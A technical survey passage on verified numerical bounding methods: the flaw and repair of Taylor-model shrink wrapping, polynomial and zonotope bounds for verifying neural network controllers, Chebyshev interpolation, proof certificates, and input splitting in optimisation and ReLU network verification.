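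### The flaw in shrink wrapping

The theorem behind shrink wrapping was wrong. Makino and Berz first transform the polynomial so that it is close to the identity, M(x) = x + S(x) on the box B = [−1, 1]ᵛ. Let d be the half-width of the remainder, s a bound on |S| and t a bound on its partial derivatives. The theorem states that multiplying M by

q = 1 + d/((1 − (v − 1)t)(1 − s))

produces a set that contains M(B) together with the remainder. Their proof considers a smaller box inside M(B). Multiplying by q moves the sides of this box outward by a certain amount, and they conclude that the boundary of M(B) must move outward by at least as much in every coordinate direction. Bünger points out that this holds for boxes but not for curved sets. Multiplication moves each point away from the origin, so a slanted or curved edge can end up lower at a given horizontal position than it was before.

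In one of Bünger's counterexamples, M leaves x₁ unchanged and maps x₂ to x₂ + α(x₁² − x₂²). With α = 0.1 and d = 0.005, the theorem gives q = 1.0069. M fixes the corner (1, 1), so the remainder can move it to (0.995, 1.005). The enlarged polynomial reaches this point only if x₂ is 1.0005, which is just outside the box, so the enclosure is unsound. Bünger proves that such failures occur for arbitrarily small s, t and d.

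Bünger's repair stretches the inputs instead of the outputs, replacing M(x) with M(qx). In its simplest form, it uses

q = 1 + d/(1 − vt),

where t now bounds the derivatives of S on the stretched box and vt must be below 1. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that every point of the old set, shifted by any permitted remainder, has a preimage in the stretched box. In the example, q becomes about 1.0084. Reaching (0.995, 1.005) now requires x₂ = 1.0075, which lies inside.

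For linear systems, S is zero and the old rule is correct, so the results in the table above are unaffected. The flaw affects nonlinear integrations by COSY and by RIOT, a solver by Ingo Eble that used the same rule. Bünger does not show that any published enclosure was wrong.

### Following an asteroid

The best-known test of Taylor models is the path of the asteroid 1997 XF11, which passes close to the Earth several times. The uncertainty in its position stretches into a curved set along its orbit. According to Neumaier, COSY followed a detailed model of the solar system for ten years, while AWA covered only one year of a much simpler problem with the Sun alone. After Makino tuned both programs, AWA completed about three revolutions. COSY's overestimation per revolution was about 1,000 times smaller, but COSY took 60 times as long.

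Bünger reports a more detailed comparison on the simpler problem, using Eble's results for the older solvers. The starting position is uncertain by ±5 × 10⁻⁸ astronomical units, about 7 km, in each coordinate. The table gives the width of the first coordinate in astronomical units:

| Solver | After 2.75 years | After 5.5 years | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA | 0.000046 | 0.00089 | 7.4 years |
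| COSY, shrink wrapping only | 0.000194 | Failed | Below 5.5 years |
| COSY, preconditioning and shrink wrapping | 0.000049 | 0.00015 | At least 23 years |
| Bünger's solver, corrected shrink wrapping | 0.000043 | 0.00012 | 7.6 years |

For the first 2.75 years, AWA is as good as the best configuration of COSY. After 5.5 years, AWA's interval is six times as wide, about 133,000 km compared with 22,000 km. Shrink wrapping alone lasted at most slightly longer than AWA in these runs, although Neumaier had attributed COSY's success to curved sets combined with shrink wrapping. Preconditioning made the long run possible. That run also used shrink wrapping in its original form, so the published theorem does not guarantee its bounds.

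AWA computed its 5.5 years in about 5 seconds, and COSY took 57 minutes on the same computer. Most of the difference comes from the polynomials. At order 10, a polynomial in the six uncertain starting values can have 8,008 coefficients, whereas a linear form has seven.

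## Polynomial bounds for networks and controllers

Polynomial bounds entered neural network verification through small networks that control physical systems, such as a car that must keep its distance from the car ahead. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) describe the usual arrangement in *POLAR*. The *plant*, the system under control, follows a differential equation x′ = f(x, u), where x is the state and u is the control. At regular intervals, the network reads the state and computes a new control, which stays constant until the next reading. Given a box of initial states, a verifier has to enclose every state the system can reach within a number of control steps. It can then check whether the enclosure avoids all unsafe states.

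The main difficulty with these networks is that each step's output affects the next step's input. Their size matters less, since most have between 2 and 12 inputs. Suppose the plant moves from x to x + u at each step and the controller computes u = −x/2, so that the state halves every time. If x lies in [−1, 1], then u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. A verifier that passes on only this interval loses the dependence of u on x and puts the next state in [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001 and the computed one about ±58, even though the bounds on the controller were exact for the range it received.

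Affine forms would solve this example because everything in it is linear. Most plants and networks are nonlinear, and they bend the set of reachable states a little further at each step. Taylor models help here because they can represent curved sets.

### How POLAR passes Taylor models through a network

POLAR writes every quantity as a Taylor model in the initial state x₀. A control step goes as follows:

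1. The program multiplies the Taylor models of a layer's inputs by the weights and adds the constants, which gives a Taylor model for each neuron's input z.
2. It computes an interval for z and approximates the activation function there by a polynomial with a remainder.
3. It inserts the Taylor model of z into that polynomial and moves all terms above the chosen order into the remainder.
4. After the last layer, the control u is a Taylor model in x₀. The program integrates the plant's equation over one control period and starts again with the resulting state.

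This keeps the link between state and control that the interval lost in the example above.

For sigmoid and tanh, step 2 can use a Taylor expansion around the middle of the interval. ReLU has no derivative at its kink and therefore no Taylor expansion there. POLAR uses a *Bernstein polynomial* instead, which needs only the values of the function at k + 1 equally spaced points. On [a, b], with t = (z − a)/(b − a), it is

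p(z) = Σ f(a + i(b − a)/k) · C(k, i) · tⁱ(1 − t)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(k, i) is the binomial coefficient. In general, POLAR bounds the error by sampling it at many points and adding a margin that depends on how steep the function can be. ReLU allows a sharper rule. The Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never lies below the function, and for an unstable ReLU the gap is largest at the kink, where it equals p(0). So POLAR returns p(z) − p(0)/2 with the remainder ±p(0)/2.

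At order 1, p is the chord, and the rule gives the Chebyshev band that DeepZ uses. At order 2 on [−2, 2], p(z) is (z + 2)²/8 and p(0) is 1/2, so

ReLU(z) = z²/8 + z/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4.

The remainder is half as wide as in the linear band. In the small network from the earlier sections, the two ReLUs add up to

y = 1/2 + x₁ + (x₁² + x₂²)/4 ± 1/2,

which lies in [−0.75, 2.5]. Affine arithmetic gave [−1, 3], and the true range is [0, 2].

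For smooth activation functions, POLAR tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps the one that leaves the smaller remainder after step 3. The polynomial it keeps can be the less accurate approximation of the activation function, because the polynomial's slope multiplies the remainder that z already has. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with two cubic approximations of the sigmoid. They report final remainders that differ by a factor of almost two, but recomputing the example gives a difference of only about 2%.

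The other addition limits the wrapping of remainders. POLAR stores each remainder box with the product of the matrices that later layers apply to it, and computes an interval only after the last layer. Huang and colleagues took these *symbolic remainders* from earlier work on differential equations. A box with a matrix attached is a zonotope, so symbolic remainders serve the same purpose as the noise symbols of affine arithmetic. Suppose a later layer of the small network adds y and d = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). The sum has a remainder of ±1 with boxes, but only ±1/2 with symbolic remainders, because the error of ReLU(z₂) cancels.

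Symbolic remainders turned out to matter more than Bernstein polynomials in a test on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a sigmoid network. With an initial radius of 0.1 and order 3, the remainder of one variable after 50 steps had these widths:

| Version of POLAR | Width of the remainder |
|---|---|
| Taylor models only | 0.0018 |
| With Bernstein polynomials | 0.0017 |
| With symbolic remainders | 0.00022 |
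| With both | 0.00022 |

With a radius of 0.4, only the version with both additions reached the last step, and only at order 4.

### Four other ways to keep the link

Verisig 2.0 also passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer. It uses only Taylor expansions, so it can't handle ReLU. It limits the growth of the remainders by preconditioning, but this was not enough for the quadrotor. According to Huang and colleagues, Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours for the first three steps, and its remainders reached 10¹⁵ in the fourth. POLAR completed all 50 steps in 21 minutes.

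ReachNN fits one Bernstein polynomial in all inputs to samples of the whole network, without analyzing each layer separately. It works for any continuous activation function, and no error builds up between layers. But a polynomial of degree 4 in each input requires 25 samples for two inputs and 15,625 for six, and bounding its error requires more.

Schilling and colleagues, whose method is part of the tool JuliaReach, use Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so the program has to convert between the two at every control step. Enclosing a curved set in a zonotope loses some of the dependence on the initial state, but the network analysis then takes little computation.

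Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, avoid the conversion by using one kind of set throughout. A *polynomial zonotope* consists of all points

c + Σ mᵢ(α)gᵢ + Σ βⱼhⱼ, with every α and β between −1 and 1,

where each mᵢ is a product of powers of the α symbols, such as α₁³α₂. The α symbols play the part of a Taylor model's variables, and the β symbols that of noise symbols for errors. The errors therefore keep their directions from layer to layer, as in affine arithmetic. When the program squares such a set, however, it replaces every product that involves a β by a new independent symbol.

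For an unstable ReLU on [l, u], the paper proposes the quadratic u(z − l)²/(u − l)², which touches zero at z = l and equals u at z = u. If u is at most −l, this is POLAR's Bernstein polynomial of order 2, so the two methods use the same curve on the small network. For sigmoid and tanh, Kochdumper and colleagues fit a quadratic to ten sample points and found this usually more accurate than a Taylor expansion.

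Control theorists have arrived at similar sets starting from zonotopes. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, keep shared symbols across the network and the plant, first in affine expressions and then in polynomial ones.

### Benchmarks and the 2026 competition

Kochdumper and colleagues report large gains in speed. For a cruise controller with six state variables, polynomial zonotopes needed 2 seconds, compared with 312 seconds for POLAR and 1,512 seconds for Verisig 2.0. But the researchers took the other tools' times from published papers, whose experiments ran on different computers.

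Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, ran seven tools on one machine, including a faster version of POLAR that processes the neurons of a layer in parallel. The table gives the seconds each tool needed to prove the property, with CORA standing for polynomial zonotopes:

| Benchmark (network inputs) | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | JuliaReach | CORA | α,β-CROWN with Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
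| Cruise control (6) | 2.8 | 1,980 | Not proved | 3.7 | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking (6) | 45.5 | Not proved | 37.3 | 33.5 | Not proved |
| Attitude control (6) | 8.6 | Not proved | 19.9 | 1.9 | Not proved |
| Quadrotor (12) | 529 | Not proved | Not proved | Unsound | Not proved |

POLAR-Express was the only tool that solved every benchmark. It was not always the fastest, despite the claim in the paper's summary that it had the best efficiency. Implementation and settings also greatly affect running times. For tanh networks, the single-threaded version is supposed to be identical to the original POLAR, but it took 4.5 seconds on a benchmark that took POLAR 312 seconds on similar hardware.

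The last column shows α,β-CROWN combined with Flow*, a Taylor model program for differential equations. α,β-CROWN wins the competitions for image classifiers, but this combination verified none of the benchmarks in the table. Wang and colleagues had passed only the output range from α,β-CROWN to Flow*, which is the mistake in the example with u = −x/2. The bounds on the network were good, but verifying the loop also requires knowing how the control depends on the state.

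By 2026, the developers of α,β-CROWN had repaired this. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest annual competition for systems with neural network controllers, where four tools ran on 12 benchmarks. The organisers deliberately do not rank the tools, but the methods that took part show where the field has moved:

| Tool | Network | Plant |
|---|---|---|
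| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN | Taylor models |
| immrax | Linear bounds from CROWN | Intervals or polytopes |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models |

CROWN-Reach now inserts the linear bounds into the Taylor models of the plant, which preserves the dependence. It also splits the set of initial states and analyses the pieces in parallel. Neither POLAR nor Verisig took part. Three of the four tools use linear bounds for the network and higher-degree polynomials, if at all, only for the plant. immrax lets the controller react continuously instead of holding the control constant between readings, so its results concern a slightly different system.

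### Why image classifiers still get linear bounds

Two obstacles keep polynomials out of image classification, where most networks use ReLU and have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

Polynomial approximations of a kink improve slowly as their order increases. For ReLU on [−2, 2], the half-width of POLAR's remainder falls from 0.5 at order 1 to 0.25 at order 2, but only to 0.12 at order 10 and 0.04 at order 100. The best quadratic, z²/4 + z/2 + 1/8, has an error of 1/8 and narrows the bound for the small network to [−0.5, 2.5]. But even the best polynomial of degree d has an error of about 0.28/d on this interval, so reducing the error tenfold takes ten times the degree. Splitting the ReLU at its kink removes the error.

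The larger obstacle is the number of coefficients, which is C(n + d, d) for a polynomial of degree d in n inputs. Neumaier notes that storage and work are both proportional to this number unless the problem is sparse.

| Inputs | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 28 | 84 | 210 |
| 784 | 785 | 308,505 | 80,931,145 | about 16 billion |

Each neuron needs its own polynomial. For a layer of 1,000 neurons that all depend on 784 pixels, double-precision coefficients take 6 megabytes at degree 1, 2.5 gigabytes at degree 2 and 650 gigabytes at degree 3. Sparsity reduces this only near the input. A neuron that sees a patch of nine pixels has 55 coefficients at degree 2, but a few layers later most neurons depend on much of the image.

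Polynomial bounds also help less with an image classifier. It runs once, so errors in its output bounds do not feed back into its input, and the verifier can use the same computation to optimise the slopes of linear bounds or divide the problem into cases.

In recent work, Kochdumper and colleagues tried polynomial zonotopes on ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks with ReLUs and five inputs. They used quadratic approximations in the first two layers and linear ones in the other four, and split the input region where necessary. On five selected problems, their method took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds. It was the fastest tool on one problem and took two to six times as long as the fastest on the others. Quadratics can therefore compete on ReLU networks with few inputs. *BERN-NN* (2022) also uses Bernstein polynomials to propagate bounds through networks. The coefficient count remains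 an obstacle, and CORA itself uses polynomial zonotopes for controllers but ordinary zonotopes in the competition for other networks.

### Chebyshev polynomials in place of Taylor series

Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have the same problem as Neumaier's example 1/(1 + x + 100x²). Their Taylor series converge only within the distance from the expansion point to the nearest point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. For the sigmoid, the nearest such points to 0 are ±πi, so its Taylor series around 0 diverges for inputs larger than about 3.14 in absolute value, even though the function is smooth there.

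Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, replace the Taylor expansion by *Chebyshev interpolation*. Instead of matching the function's derivatives at one point, the polynomial matches its values at points across the whole range, more densely placed near the ends. On a range of half-width w, with the nearest singular point at distance d above the centre, the error shrinks with the degree N roughly like ρ⁻ᴺ, where

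ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

This ρ is always greater than 1, so a higher degree always helps eventually. Xie and Alanwar prove that for functions like the sigmoid no high-degree Taylor polynomial can meet a fixed small tolerance once w exceeds d. Chebyshev polynomials can do so for any w, with a degree that grows roughly in proportion to w. For the sigmoid on [−4, 4], the largest errors are:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
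|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The rest of the method is unchanged. The set is still a polynomial zonotope, and the program substitutes it into the new polynomial and adds a remainder, using the smallest of several proven bounds. Xie and Alanwar name affine arithmetic as a precedent because its Chebyshev mode already chose the best line over the whole range. Their interpolation extends the idea to higher degrees, though the polynomial it gives is only nearly optimal.

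In closed loops the gain is much smaller than this table suggests. In the TORA benchmark, a rotating weight has to steady a cart on a spring. With the published initial box and a sigmoid controller, Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials of degree 4 give sets whose widths agree to eight digits. Xie and Alanwar therefore enlarged the box. With the box at 70 times its original size, the Taylor set was 1.6 times as wide as the Chebyshev set after the ten control steps, and with the box at 75.5 times, it was 3.6 times as wide. Taylor models could complete the run with the box enlarged up to 76 times, and Chebyshev polynomials up to 102 times, a ratio of 1.34. This ratio was 1.67 for a tanh controller, but only 1.05 for cruise control and between 1.07 and 1.22 for three families of systems without networks.

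Xie and Alanwar report ratios of 1.09 to 1.22, down from 1.33 to 1.38 in their first runs. Much of the earlier apparent advantage came from a weak baseline, a Taylor version whose remainders were 9 to 30 times larger than the true error. Their bounds apply to a discrete-time model of the plant, whereas Taylor model programs such as Flow* enclose the continuous motion.

For classifiers, the paper keeps the number of coefficients small by varying only the brightness and contrast of the whole image. With these two variables, a polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients. The usual approach of varying every pixel separately would need 784 variables. The network classifies 784-pixel images of digits and has six hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons. When only the contrast varied, by up to 30% in either direction, the classification was provably constant over the full range for 58 of 60 digits with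 Chebyshev polynomials, 52 with Taylor polynomials, and none with intervals. Switching from Taylor to Chebyshev polynomials does not help for ReLU, and on single ReLU layers it gave wider bounds.

Neumaier reports that Krückeberg, Kaucher, Miranker and others made extensive use of Chebyshev expansions with error bounds around 1980 for functions of one variable, partly under the name *ultra-arithmetic*. A comparison by Kaucher and Miranker suggested that Chebyshev expansions could be more accurate than Taylor expansions by orders of magnitude. Neumaier thought this was probably because of how the two treat high powers in a product. Suppose a program that keeps terms up to degree 3 has to remove x⁴ on [−1, 1]. Taylor arithmetic replaces x⁴ by its range [0, 1], while Chebyshev arithmetic replaces it by x² − 1/8 ± 1/8, whose error is a quarter as wide.

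Xie and Alanwar mention ultra-arithmetic in a single clause. They add shared symbols for many variables and repeated passes through a controller, which the older work on one variable did not have. But they use Chebyshev polynomials only for activation functions and other nonlinear functions. The polynomial zonotope stores ordinary powers, and the program has to reduce it to a fixed degree, so the saving that Neumaier described for products may still be available. In 2002 he suggested that it was time to reassess ultra-arithmetic, which he thought had failed to catch on because the papers were needlessly abstract, computers were not ready for it and its proponents stopped working on it.

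### From numerical bounds to formal proofs

One result in the benchmark table is unsound. Wang and colleagues found that CORA's sets for the quadrotor did not cover their simulated trajectories. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody has formally verified a zonotope tool of this kind, and that proving such highly tuned numerical code correct would take a prohibitive amount of work. They instead run the fast tool without any guarantee and check its result with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

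The result is a *control envelope*, which lists the permitted controls for each state. The prover has to show that if the system starts a control period with a permitted control, it stays safe throughout the period and again has a permitted control available at the end. By induction, the system is then safe forever, whichever permitted controls it uses. A neural network could therefore act as the controller without any analysis of its layers, if a simple program replaces every control outside the envelope with a permitted one.

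The proof uses Taylor models to bound the motion during the period. Hellwig and colleagues construct the polynomial by repeated integration, starting from the initial set, and derive the error bound inside the prover's logic. Finally, they show that the zonotope reached at the end of the period lies inside the permitted one. A general decision procedure for such formulas is far too slow when there are many dimensions, so a numerical solver searches for a *witness* that the prover can check quickly.

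For two zonotopes with the same centre, a standard witness of containment is a matrix Γ that expresses the inner generators through the outer ones, G_in = G_outΓ, where the absolute values in each row of Γ add up to at most 1. In the small network, the first layer produces a diamond with generators (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the box around it has generators (2, 0) and (0, 2). The matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) turns the box's generators into the diamond's, and the absolute values in each row add up to 1. Finding Γ can involve any amount of floating-point arithmetic, but checking it takes one exact matrix product and a few sums.

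Traut and Immler instead verify the Taylor model program itself, so they can trust all its results. Hellwig and colleagues need a new proof for each envelope, but they can use any tool to find the envelope, even one with errors, because a wrong envelope would fail the check.

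## Splitting the input region

When a bound is too wide to answer a question, a program can cut the input region into smaller boxes and bound the function on each of them. *Input splitting* works the same way with every kind of bound:

1. Bound the function over the current box.
2. If the bound answers the question for this box, set the box aside.
3. Otherwise, cut the box and go back to step 1 with each piece, unless the pieces would be smaller than a chosen limit.

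Tighter bounds take longer to compute but let the program discard larger boxes. Whether they save time overall depends mainly on how fast the bounds tighten as the boxes shrink.

### Searching for a curve

Comba and Stolfi tested this on a plane curve, the points in the square [−2, 2]² where

x² + y² + xy − (xy)²/2 − 1/4 = 0.

If the computed range over a box excludes 0, the curve doesn't enter that box. The program stopped splitting at cells of side 1/8. The square contains 1,024 such cells, and the curve enters only 66 of them.

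| | Evaluations | Empty cells kept |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 847 | 180 |
| Affine arithmetic | 451 | 4 |

Testing all the smallest cells directly would take 1,024 evaluations, so splitting with intervals saved only 17%. An affine evaluation takes longer than an interval one, and the table does not show running times. Comba and Stolfi still expected a net gain in ray tracing, where a single empty cell kept by mistake can lead to thousands of useless intersection tests. When de Figueiredo applied the same idea to finding where two curved surfaces meet, the affine version produced much smaller subdivisions and ran faster.

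### Why smaller boxes help affine bounds more

For x(10 − x), narrowing the input from [3, 5] to [3.9, 4.1] left the interval result five times as wide as the true range, while the affine result went from 1.5 times as wide to 1.05 times. Splitting bounds the function over all of [3, 5] by cutting the interval into N equal pieces, bounding the function on each, and taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. The true range over [3, 5] is [21, 25].

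| Pieces | Intervals | Affine, quick rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [15, 35] | [21, 27] |
| 10 | [20.4, 26] | [21, 25.02] |
| 100 | [20.94, 25.1] | [21, 25.0002] |

With N pieces, the excess width is 16/N for interval arithmetic and 2/N² for affine arithmetic. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 1,600 pieces with interval arithmetic and 15 with affine arithmetic.

The difference is larger with several inputs, because the program has to cut the region in every direction. Stolfi and de Figueiredo estimate that if intervals overestimate by a factor σ and there are n inputs, affine arithmetic may reduce the number of evaluations by a factor of σⁿ. They also make the stronger claim that meeting a tolerance δ takes on the order of 1/δⁿ evaluations with intervals but should take on the order of 1/δ^(n/2) with affine arithmetic, provided that the program keeps the results as zonotopes instead of converting them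 to intervals.

This condition matters when the tolerance applies to each piece separately, as in drawing a graph. Suppose we want to enclose the graph of x(10 − x) on [3, 5] in pieces of equal width, none more than 0.01 high at any x. Interval arithmetic needs 2,000 boxes. Converting each affine result to an interval still leaves 800, because an upright box must be as tall as the rise of the curve across it. The affine forms of x and x(10 − x) together describe a parallelogram that tilts with the curve, and 15 of these are enough. Converting to intervals does not have this drawback when we only want the overall range, as in the table above.

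The claim also assumes a smooth function and boxes that are already fairly small. The exponent n/2 still grows with the number of inputs: for ten inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, 1/δ^(n/2) is 10¹⁰, which is far less than 10²⁰ but still large.

### Mixed results in global optimisation

To find a function's minimum, a program can remember the lowest value it has found at any point and discard every box whose lower bound is higher. Messine first compared the bounds alone, on 10,000 random polynomials of degree 4 in two variables. These are the average lower bounds on boxes of different widths, where higher is better:

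| Box width | Intervals | Centred form with derivatives | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −18,639 | −85,987 | −26,838 |
| 1 | −43.2 | −74.9 | −45.1 |
| 0.5 | −17.5 | −18.8 | −12.9 |
| 0.1 | −3.14 | −1.59 | −1.36 |
| 0.01 | −0.183 | 0.014 | 0.017 |

Affine arithmetic gives looser bounds than plain intervals on wide boxes, because its quadratic error term is the largest part of the result. As the boxes shrink, it becomes the tighter method somewhere between widths 1 and 0.5. A search that starts with large boxes therefore gains nothing from affine forms at first.

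Messine then ran complete searches on ten polynomials. The gains in the number of iterations varied enormously:

| Polynomial | Intervals | Centred form with derivatives | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random quartic, 2 variables | 73,398 | 1,572 | 1,161 |
| Goldstein–Price function, 2 variables | Unfinished at 100,000 | 6,657 | 2,068 |
| Cubic, 2 variables | 6,333 | 1,363 | 1,344 |
| Degree 6, 3 variables | 25,087 | 13,311 | 13,064 |
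| Degree 6, 2 variables | 4,598 | 4,266 | 4,260 |

On the last polynomial, affine arithmetic needed 7% fewer iterations than interval arithmetic but took slightly longer. On average, the best variant of the centred form needed fewer iterations than standard affine arithmetic (2,794 versus 3,216) but about three times as much computing time.

In searches of this kind, the program often cannot discard a cluster of small boxes around the minimum. At a distance d from a typical minimum, the function rises by roughly d². If the lower bound on a box of width w is too low by about wᵅ, the program can discard the box only if d² is larger than wᵅ, so all boxes within a distance of about w^(α/2) remain. With n variables, their number is proportional to w^(n(α/2 − 1)). For intervals, α is 1, and the number of remaining boxes grows as the boxes shrink. For α = 2 the number stays about the same, and for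 α = 3 the cluster disappears. Messine conjectured that affine forms reach α = 2 for polynomials, and the experiments fit this conjecture. On the last polynomial in the table, though, more than 1,000 boxes remained with every method.

Ninin and colleagues later used affine bounds in the same kind of search on constrained problems. The search can then also discard a box when the bounds prove that no point in it satisfies the constraints.

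Tests of Taylor models gave equally mixed results. In *Taylor Series Models in Deterministic Global Optimization*, Kearfott and Arazyan took two problems that had given their interval software trouble. The first was finding the roots of a degree-18 polynomial from chemical engineering. The polynomial has no root on [1.35, 1.37], where its true range is [0.0111, 0.0431]. Interval arithmetic gave [−1381, 1384], and a Taylor model of degree 5 gave [0.0090, 0.0431]. Interval arithmetic could exclude a root near 1.36 only on pieces about 2 × 10⁻⁷ wide, so it would need about 100,000 evaluations to rule out what one Taylor model did.

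The second problem was a system of six equations of degree 4 in six unknowns. For the first equation, the computed widths were:

| Box width | Intervals | Taylor model, degree 4 | Sampled range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.85 | 8.49 | 6.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.0588 | 0.0508 | 0.0505 |

The Taylor model bound was wider than the interval bound on the largest box and only 10% to 14% narrower on the others. At that time COSY bounded the polynomial part with simple interval arithmetic, without the linear dominated bounder. But the sampled ranges show that even perfect bounds would have narrowed the intervals by only 9% to 14%, so the problem was hard for reasons other than overestimation.

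Kearfott and Arazyan suspected the coupling between the equations, and Kearfott and Walster (2002), in *Symbolic Preconditioning with Taylor Models*, tested a remedy. Solvers for such systems use an interval version of Newton's method, which narrows a box around a solution. They first combine the equations so that each depends mainly on one unknown. For example, adding the equations

x₁³ − x₂³ = 0 and x₁³ + x₂³ = 2.1

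eliminates x₂. But if the program has already replaced the derivatives with intervals, the x₂ terms no longer cancel. Starting from [0.7, 1.3] for both unknowns, the interval method returns [0.667, 1.401], which is no progress at all. Combining the formulas first gives [1.0098, 1.0341]. (Kearfott and Walster print [1.0032, 1.0114], which excludes the true solution, about 1.0164.) Taylor models make this possible for general functions, because a program can add their coefficients before it computes any range.

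On a harder system with five unknowns, the searches took:

| Use of Taylor models | Boxes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121,151 | 1,762 |
| To bound the equations | 8,422 | 1,259 |
| In the Newton step | 3,562 | 154 |
| Both | 2,961 | 395 |

Bounding the equations with Taylor models reduced the number of boxes by a factor of 14 but the time by only 29%, because each Taylor evaluation took about 65 times as long as an interval one. Most of the benefit came from the Newton step. The next larger system, with seven unknowns, was still unsolved after 200,000 boxes.

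### What changes with a kink

For smooth functions, affine errors shrink quadratically with the width of the input range, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short interval. A ReLU has a kink at 0, which remains however narrow the range around it becomes. On a range [l, u] of width w centred on 0, the ReLU's error −ul/(2(u − l)) equals w/8, while the error for z² is w²/8. Making the range ten times narrower therefore reduces the ReLU's error by a factor of ten and that of z² by a factor of a hundred. However, the ReLU's error drops to zero once the range excludes the kink, while z² has some error on any range of nonzero width.

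Both effects appear in the small network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Cut the input square at x₁ = 0. In the half with positive x₁, both neurons receive values in [−1, 2], so the slope is 2/3 and the offset and error are 1/3. This gives y = (4/3)x₁ + 2/3 ± 2/3. Cutting this half again at x₂ = 0 leaves one neuron stable and the other with inputs in [−1, 1]:

| Box | True range | Affine bound |
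|---|---|---|
| Whole square | [0, 2] | [−1, 3] |
| x₁ in [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [−2/3, 4/3] |
| x₁ in [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 8/3] |
| x₁ in [0, 1], x₂ in [0, 1] or [−1, 0] | [0, 2] | [0, 5/2] |

More cuts cannot remove the error completely, because the kinks lie on the diagonals of the square and some boxes will always straddle them. On a small square of side h in the corner at x₁ = x₂ = 1, the true range is [2 − 2h, 2], the affine bound is [2 − 2h, 2 + h/2], and the interval bound is [2 − 2h, 2 + h]. The affine bound is 1.25 times as wide as the true range and the interval bound 1.5 times as wide, however small h is.

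Judging by these ratios, affine arithmetic has lost most of its advantage. It keeps a large one in the complete search. Suppose a verifier has to prove an upper limit on y slightly above 2 and cuts every undecided square into four. Away from the diagonals both neurons are stable and the affine bound is exact, so the verifier has to keep cutting only at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1). The interval bound is too high by h on every square along the edge x₁ = 1, whether or not a kink crosses it. The total number of squares to bound is then:

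| To prove | Intervals | Affine |
|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 2.1 | 125 | 29 |
| y ≤ 2.01 | 1,021 | 53 |

So the advantage carries over to ReLU networks, but for a different reason: it comes from the boxes without a kink, and it requires many such boxes. But in a network with thousands of neurons, nearly every box of practical size will contain some kinks.

### ReluVal and the choice of where to cut

ReluVal combines its symbolic intervals with input splitting. It bounds the output over a box and, if the bound does not prove the property, runs the network at the box's midpoint to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it cuts one input range in half. Wang and colleagues prove that dividing every input range into N parts reduces the error of plain interval bounds at least in proportion to 1/N. With d inputs, this produces Nᵈ boxes, so dividing each of five input ranges into ten parts produces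 100,000 boxes.

The choice of which input to cut therefore matters. ReluVal uses the *smear* function from interval optimisation, which multiplies the width of each input's range by the largest possible size of the output's derivative with respect to that input. In the earlier aircraft example, the output is s + 2t with s in [4, 6] and t in [1, 5], so the scores are 2 × 1 = 2 for s and 4 × 2 = 8 for t. Plain intervals gave [0, 22] for the whole box. Cutting t in half narrows this to [2, 20], while cutting s in half narrows it only to [1, 21]. To bound the derivatives in a network, ReluVal runs a backward pass with intervals, in which an unstable ReLU can have any slope in [0, 1]. If the derivative with respect to an input never changes sign over a box, the verifier needs to check only the two ends of that input's range.

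Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with the exact solver Reluplex on 15 properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. ReluVal was faster on all of them, but the speedup varied widely. On one property, ReluVal took 0.1 seconds and Reluplex took 2,556; on another, ReluVal took 117,243 seconds and Reluplex took 123,420. The median speedup was at least 107-fold.

Most of the speed came from combining splitting with better bounds. Compared with plain intervals, symbolic intervals reduced the average depth of the tree of splits by 49% and the running time by 99.99%. A 49% reduction in depth can save this much time because halving the depth of a balanced binary tree reduces the number of boxes to its square root. Using the smear rule to choose which input to split took up to 96% less time than splitting inputs in a fixed order.

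These times are from 2018 and are now of historical interest, since polynomial zonotopes with input splitting later took under half a second on some ACAS Xu problems.

Splitting helps much less with images. Cutting each pixel's range once in a 784-pixel digit image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. ReluVal proved that 956 of 1,000 such images keep their class when each pixel changes by at most 1, and 721 when each pixel changes by at most 2. For larger changes, the proportion proved soon fell toward zero, and more runs reached the time limit.

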